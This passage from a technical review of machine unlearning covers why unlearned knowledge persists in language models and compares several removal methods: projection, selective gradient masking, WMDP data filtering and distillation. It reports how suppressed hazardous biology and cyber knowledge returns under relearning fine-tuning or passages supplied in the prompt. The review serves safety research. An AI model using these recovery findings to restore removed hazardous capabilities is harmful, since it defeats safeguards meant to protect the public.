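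They also calculated what a clean removal costs when the directions are close but not identical. If ρ is the cosine between them, any linear map that keeps A and deletes B must amplify some vectors by at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

The projection rule has the same cost for similar keys. At ρ = 0.98, the factor is about 5.

The silent output still received a usable signal. Restoring only the threshold of B's output raised the chance of ranking an input with B above one without it from 50.5% to 81.5%. The recovery was incomplete, since the output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Samanta and colleagues also tried a change that only made the output larger, and the output then responded more strongly to inputs without B. A revived output is therefore evidence of retained knowledge only if it distinguishes inputs with B from inputs without it.

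These results support the idea that crowding leads to hiding, but the first half of the network was fixed in these tests, so training could not have removed B from it. When that half was allowed to change at the same rate as the rest, the length of B's vector shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the threshold no longer helped. Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken B, because B's contribution interfered with them, though more flexible probes still found traces of B. Crowding therefore makes it harder to delete a feature cleanly, but it also means that training on the retained features can weaken the unwanted one.

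Alon and Dar (2025) tested unlearning in larger networks. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, they varied the width of several image classifiers and tuned five unlearning methods separately for each width. Wide networks, which fitted at least 99.9% of their training examples, usually gave a much better trade-off between unlearning and accuracy on new images than narrow ones. Unlearning changed their answers near the forgotten images and left them mostly the same elsewhere. Narrow networks sometimes scored well on privacy, but only because they had memorized little before unlearning.

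These results fit the theory of crosstalk, since a network with more room can change one answer with less harm to others. But they only concern that harm. Alon and Dar judged forgetting by the networks' errors and losses on the forgotten images, which can't show whether the weights still held the information. Removing facts from language models also mostly didn't become easier when Deeb and Roger stopped protecting everything else, as it should have if a lack of room had been the obstacle.

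### Or does it have room to spare?

The opposite explanation is that the old content stays because nothing else requires the space. Suppose an unlearning request covers a million facts of 50 bits each. Those 50 million bits are about 0.4% of the 14 billion that a model with 7 billion parameters can hold, and an unlearning run adds very little that could replace them. Marking each fact as one to withhold would take about one bit instead of 50, and a rule that covers a whole subject would take far less.

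Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) explain in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* why the retain set doesn't help. A model is overparameterized if it has enough adjustable weights to fit its training data exactly in many different ways. In linear regression, for example, the gradient (x·θ − y)x is zero if the prediction x·θ already equals the target y. The original model fits both the retain set and the forget set exactly, so both gradients are zero. Block and colleagues prove that any single update built from these gradients leaves the weights unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds.

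The original model already meets the goal of fitting the retained data, although it has forgotten nothing. For example, a linear model with two weights might be trained on a retained example with input (1, 0) and an example to be forgotten with input (0.6, 0.8), both with target 1. The weights (1, 0.5) fit both examples. The retained example determines only the first weight, so training on it will never change the second. The second weight therefore still depends on the forgotten target, and would be −2 if that target had been −1.

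Block and colleagues also require the unlearned model to be the simplest one that fits the retained data. If complexity is measured by the sum of squared weights, the simplest model has weights (1, 0), and no trace of the forgotten example remains. Their algorithm searches for smaller weights while moving only at right angles to the retained examples' gradients. This is related to null-space unlearning, but it shrinks whatever isn't needed to fit the retained data instead of pushing the forgotten answers towards mistakes.

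The theorem applies only in part to language models. They can't fit all their training text exactly, and their usual loss never reaches zero. Gradient ascent can also start once there is a small error to amplify, and RMU uses a different loss on the forget set. But as in the theorem, a retain set the model already handles well has little effect on anything else in the weights.

Spare capacity makes it easier for unlearned facts to survive and later return, but they could survive in a full model too, because unlearning adds little to what the model has to store. Adding 50 million bits of new facts to a completely full 7-billion-parameter model would displace about 0.4% of its content. Unless something directed the loss at the forget set, only about 0.4% of the hazardous facts would be lost. Hopfield networks that overwrite their own memories likewise lose patterns by age rather than by subject.

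Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments give a second reason to doubt that capacity is the cause. Gradient ascent mostly removed birthdays from Llama 3 8B but left historical years in place. The model had the same number of parameters, and therefore about the same capacity, in all their experiments, so neither a shortage nor a surplus of capacity can explain the difference.

### More than one copy

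A well-known fact appears in many pretraining texts, in different wordings and often in several languages. If the model stores it more than once, unlearning may disable one copy and leave others that further training can bring back into use. By contrast, the model learned the birthdays in one short course of training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which would also explain the difference, whether or not the model stores multiple copies.

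Other findings also suggest that a model can store copies of a fact in several places. Hase and colleagues could change facts by editing almost any layer, and Verma and colleagues found that the English and Hindi keys for the same fact barely overlap. RMU changes the MLP weights of only three layers, so copies could remain in many other places.

The leaks that Reisizadeh and colleagues found in many layers are weaker evidence of separate copies of a fact than they seem. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a fact that one layer looks up remains readable in later layers, even if the model stored it only once. Showing that there are separate copies would require disabling one and finding that another still supplies the answer.

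Redundancy also depends on capacity. Storing the million facts three times would take 150 million bits, only 1.1% of the model's limit. A model with little spare capacity could store fewer copies. Spare capacity may therefore contribute indirectly, by letting training store the same fact in several places.

### Answers the model can work out

A model doesn't need to store an answer it can derive from other knowledge. Unlearning the documents that contain the answer then changes little, because the model still has the premises. This matters particularly for WMDP, which supplies biology papers and computer security documents as forget sets that exclude the test questions by design.

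Hu and colleagues checked how far the questions depend on these documents. They searched the matching collection for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one of these words appeared in the documents for 92.9% of biosecurity answers but only 46.1% of cybersecurity answers. They then read the first five cybersecurity matches and found that only one document contained information that would help with the answer. The other four matches were coincidences. In one, the question concerned memory addresses, while the document used "address" for the identifier of a network card.

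From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the documents teach roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. But with only five matches, one success could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, so the documents might teach almost none of the questions or as many as a third. Even then, most of the questions would fall outside the supplied documents. The 92.9% figure for biosecurity may be too high, because they did not read those matches and some of them may be coincidences too.

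One of the five questions asks for the output of a short program. A model that can follow code can work out the answer even if no document contains it. This helps explain why SHRED, which targets what the documents contain, lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points. RMU disturbs the model's handling of the whole subject and lowers the score much further, but it also damages harmless knowledge. A low WMDP score can therefore reflect a damaged ability to reason about security, and that ability can return even if the model stores no hazardous facts.

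Deeb and Roger chose facts that are hard to infer from one another, so derivation can't explain most of their results. Derivation is least plausible for the years of historical events, although a model may narrow these down from related events it still knows. It is more plausible for the WMDP questions they kept, even though they removed questions that depended on skills or on the same information as other questions.

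Limited capacity explains the damage to other facts better than it explains why unlearned facts return. The strongest evidence that unlearned facts persist comes from those that survived when the unlearning did not have to preserve any other knowledge. The contrast with the birthdays suggests that how a model learned a fact matters more than how full the model is.

### Separating the four explanations

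None of these experiments independently varied the load, the number of copies and whether a fact could be derived from others. Experiments with invented biographies could do this, because researchers have already measured how many bits a small transformer can store from such biographies. They could train models of one size on biographies of different numbers of people, so that the facts fill a tenth, half or nearly all of the capacity. Changing the width instead, as Alon and Dar did, would also change how much the keys overlap.

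Within each model, some facts would appear in a single wording and others in several invented languages. Some would follow from other facts by a rule, and the rest would be random. Every fact should appear equally often, because the number of exposures strongly affects storage. The researchers would then unlearn the same number of facts in each model until all the models performed equally badly on them, train on some of the forgotten facts again and test the others. A control model that had never seen the forget set would receive the same final training. The explanations predict different results:

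| Explanation | What to change | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Too little room | Store more facts, with the retain set protected | Higher in fuller models, and much lower once the protection is gone |
| Spare room | After unlearning, add the same amount of new random facts to each model | Lower in fuller models, because the new facts overwrite more |
| Several copies | Present each fact in more languages, but unlearn it in only one | Higher with more languages, and lower if unlearning covers all of them |
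| Derivation | Keep or remove the facts from which the answer follows | High only if those facts remain, and equally high in the control |

The control is essential for the last row because a model that knows the premises can give the answer without ever having seen it. The design also needs a check on general performance, because otherwise a model that had collapsed would be counted as having forgotten. If the birthday case is a guide, the number of languages will probably affect recovery more than the load does.

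## What full removal requires, and separating knowledge during training

A relearning test can expose knowledge that unlearning left behind, but it doesn't define full removal. The retraining standard does, by requiring a match with a model trained without the forget set. Because training involves random choices, the exact version of this standard compares probability distributions. If D is the training data and F the forget set, unlearning is exact when

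distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

Approximate versions allow a small distance between the two distributions, either in the weights or in the outputs.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use "machine unlearning" only for this aim. They accept the awkward consequence that the model must also lose any ability it gained from the forget set. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Full removal would undo that improvement, even on problems that were never in the data. A model that only refused to answer the original problems would pass many current tests without meeting the standard.

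The same standard can require a model to keep an answer. If a newspaper asks a developer to remove its article about the Eiffel Tower, a model retrained without it would still place the tower in Paris, because thousands of other documents contain that fact.

Safety work usually aims instead to remove a capability, regardless of which documents it came from. For example, a developer may want a model that can't help anyone make a weapon. Retraining without a particular set of virology papers wouldn't be enough if the model could learn the same methods from other text or work them out from what it kept. The developer would also like to keep any harmless ability that those papers contributed, which the retraining standard forbids. Yoon and colleagues call such aims policy-defined, because someone has to decide whether to remove only instructions for weapons or also the chemistry behind them.

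The two aims need different tests. A method that pushes the score for removed TOFU authors to zero has gone past the retraining standard, because even a retrained model scores well above zero. When the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, an unlearned model that still answers correctly fails the test, even if a retrained model also answers correctly.

### The order of earlier training

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that a large class of methods, which they call local, can't match retraining in general. Local methods use only gradients on the forget set. Gradient ascent without a retain term is local, and so is NPO, whose updates shrink as the forget answers become less likely.

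Their proof uses linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them. The models end up with slightly different weights. Let Δ₀ be this difference, and let the rows of X be the inputs of k forget examples. Each step of gradient ascent adds (2η/k)Xᵀ(Xθ − y) to the weights θ, where η is the step size. The targets y are the same for both models, so they cancel in the difference, which after t steps is

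Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,  with M = (2η/k)XᵀX

Any part of Δ₀ that lies along the forget inputs grows exponentially, as the error on a forget example does, while any part at right angles to all of them stays the same. Eventually the gap between the two models is so large that they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

The retrained model may also depend on the order of training, so each training history could have its own target. The argument still holds, because the gap between two such targets is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. A more serious limitation is that running gradient ascent for that long would move almost any model far from its retrained version, whatever its history. The practical importance of the result therefore depends on how soon the unlearned models diverge.

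Yu and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of each of five Llama and Qwen models, which had about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same four datasets in sequence, changing only the position of the refusals: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO).

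The versions separated within a few steps, in some cases when they had started with nearly identical predictions. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. In Llama 3.2 1B, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 5.3 to 7.9 if the refusals had come earlier, but by 0.18 if they had come last. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

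This seems to contradict Deeb and Roger, who found that recently learned birthdays were easier to remove than historical years learned in pretraining. But they measured whether answers came back after retraining, while Yu and colleagues measured how quickly answers became unlikely.

Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B two wordings of a compliant answer to each of 40 unsafe prompts, along with a refusal, in six orders. They then made the model unlearn one of the wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely, and in the other two, both did.

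These experiments show that training history affects the result of unlearning, but they don't measure how far each result is from a retrained model. The theorem covers only gradient ascent in a linear model, so extending it to every local method is an extrapolation. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use a retain set, as many practical methods do, and methods that prepare for unlearning during training.

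### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

Another kind of extra information is which weights hold the unwanted knowledge. A method that changed only those weights might leave the rest of the model intact. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on TOFU with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers used three published techniques to choose the 10% of value vectors (columns of W₂) most relevant to the forget set. Restricting NPO to these vectors gave a worse trade-off between forgetting and retention than restricting it to a random 10%.

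The techniques may have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones. They fine-tuned each model on the retain set, then on the forget set while changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. To unlearn the forget set, they changed either those vectors or a different 10%. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures, changing the right vectors was never significantly better (every p-value was above 0.3).

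This result, however, concerns only outputs. The vectors that had learned the forget set stayed exactly as they were when unlearning changed the others, so the information was still in the weights. Lee and colleagues also adjusted each set of vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set, and the other vectors did this about as well as those that had learned it. This makes sense in a linear memory because its output is a sum over neurons, so changing some columns can cancel what others contribute.

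Existing unlearning methods may also work by cancelling. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) examines vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect. Directly deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

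*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) looked at both location and relearning. The researchers further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's text change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups supplied the forget set. They measured a method's precision as the probability that a random weight assigned to the forget groups showed more sign of unlearning than a random weight not assigned to them. Guessing would give 0.5.

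For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A simple gradient method restricted to the weights known to hold the addresses scored 0.915, but that score is high by design, so the relearning test is more informative. Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models on details of other invented people, then prompted them 200 times for each forgotten address. The restricted method leaked the fewest addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which select the weights to change, leaked a large share.

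This suggests that location matters more for removing knowledge than for suppressing it, but the evidence is limited. SimNPO resisted relearning equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. The method with the known location also had a different objective from the others, so location may not explain its whole advantage. Unlike in ordinary training, where gradients determine where a fact is stored, each group's details were scattered over random weights. Gradient-based unlearning might therefore find the right weights more easily in an ordinary model than it did here.

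### Selective gradient masking

If nobody can reliably find the right weights afterwards, a developer can choose them before training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. The label on each piece of text determines whether it can change the weights reserved for the unwanted subject, the other weights or both:

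| Training text | How the model runs | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Normally | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | With the reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Normally | All weights |

For text on the unwanted subject, the training program computes every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients for all but the reserved weights to zero before making the update. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

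Deleting the reserved weights should leave fewer errors than deleting a pair under the projection rule, because the other weights have already been trained with the reserved ones switched off.

The unlabelled text makes the method tolerant of labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights predict the unwanted subject well, an unlabelled passage about it mostly changes those weights, even though the method doesn't restrict the changes to them. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. With the reserved weights deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked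 into the rest of the model. Larger models leaked less, which is encouraging, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

Their second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with two filters, one that left out biology articles and a strict one that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking made the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the related subjects, the masked model did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the one filtered only for biology. An article on medicine can contain some biology, and masking apparently let the model learn the medicine while most of the biology went into the reserved weights.

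Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on biology again, until its loss on biology text matched that of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter, biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million biology tokens, so relearning biology after masking took about two thirds as much biology text as learning it the first time, and relearning it after RMU took about a tenth.

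Masking slows training on general knowledge by 5% to 6%. A single run yields two models, one with the reserved weights for trusted users and one without them for everyone else. But the developer has to choose the unwanted subject before training, so the method can't handle later removal requests. The models were also too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so a higher loss on biology text is the only evidence that they had lost an ability.

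### Filtering the training data

Filtering leaves unwanted text out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents that accompany WMDP, then removed every document in the main training text that contained at least two of those terms, 8.4% of the total. For a shorter final stage of training, one version of the filter sent documents with at least two terms to a small classifier and kept those it rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

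The filtered models showed no measurable loss of knowledge outside biology. A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options. Without options, the filtered models scored no better than guessing.

The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal vectors for harmful text, much as RMU does. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

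This attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on, since WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. The filter's key terms also came from the same text collection used in the attack, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test.

Filters handle mislabelled text badly in both directions. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. The model also learns normally from any hazardous text the filter misses. In the experiment with Spanish, missing even a small share of the text made filtering much less effective, while masking lost its effect much more slowly.

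A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answers, the filtered models did well on the questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have the same weakness to information in the prompt.

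### Distilling an unlearned model

Masking and filtering have to happen during training. Distillation can start from a finished model, because it trains a second model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of the first, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses this to produce a student without the knowledge that unlearning only suppressed in the teacher.

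The researchers first tested whether matching a model's outputs to those of a model that had never learned the unwanted knowledge would be enough to remove it. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English one until their outputs barely differed. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model now met the retraining standard. But when they trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English model did. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean at about the same speed as the English model. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept some of its Korean, even though this no longer showed in its outputs.

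A developer has no such English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. Students trained from random weights were much slower to relearn than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In a test where the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the teacher made with RMU had only 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, and its student resisted relearning less than the other students did.

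Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for a complete replacement of the weights. A larger α makes relearning slower but takes more training to repair. At the strongest settings, the student was about as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing power. Only about 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. Unlabelled text should also do less harm here than in filtering, because the student learns the teacher's predictions for a passage and not the words that actually follow.

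The results were weaker on WMDP. With Gemma 2 2B and an α of 0.25, distillation made relearning slower but lowered the MMLU score by about 5% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation text, 0.015% of the model's original training data. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that more text would solve the problem in a model of this size.

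Distillation serves the safety aim better than it meets the retraining standard, because a student copies whatever the teacher still does, including general abilities that came from the forget set. If a developer unlearned the competitor's mathematical solutions and then distilled the model, the student could end up without the solutions but with the mathematical skill the teacher gained from them.
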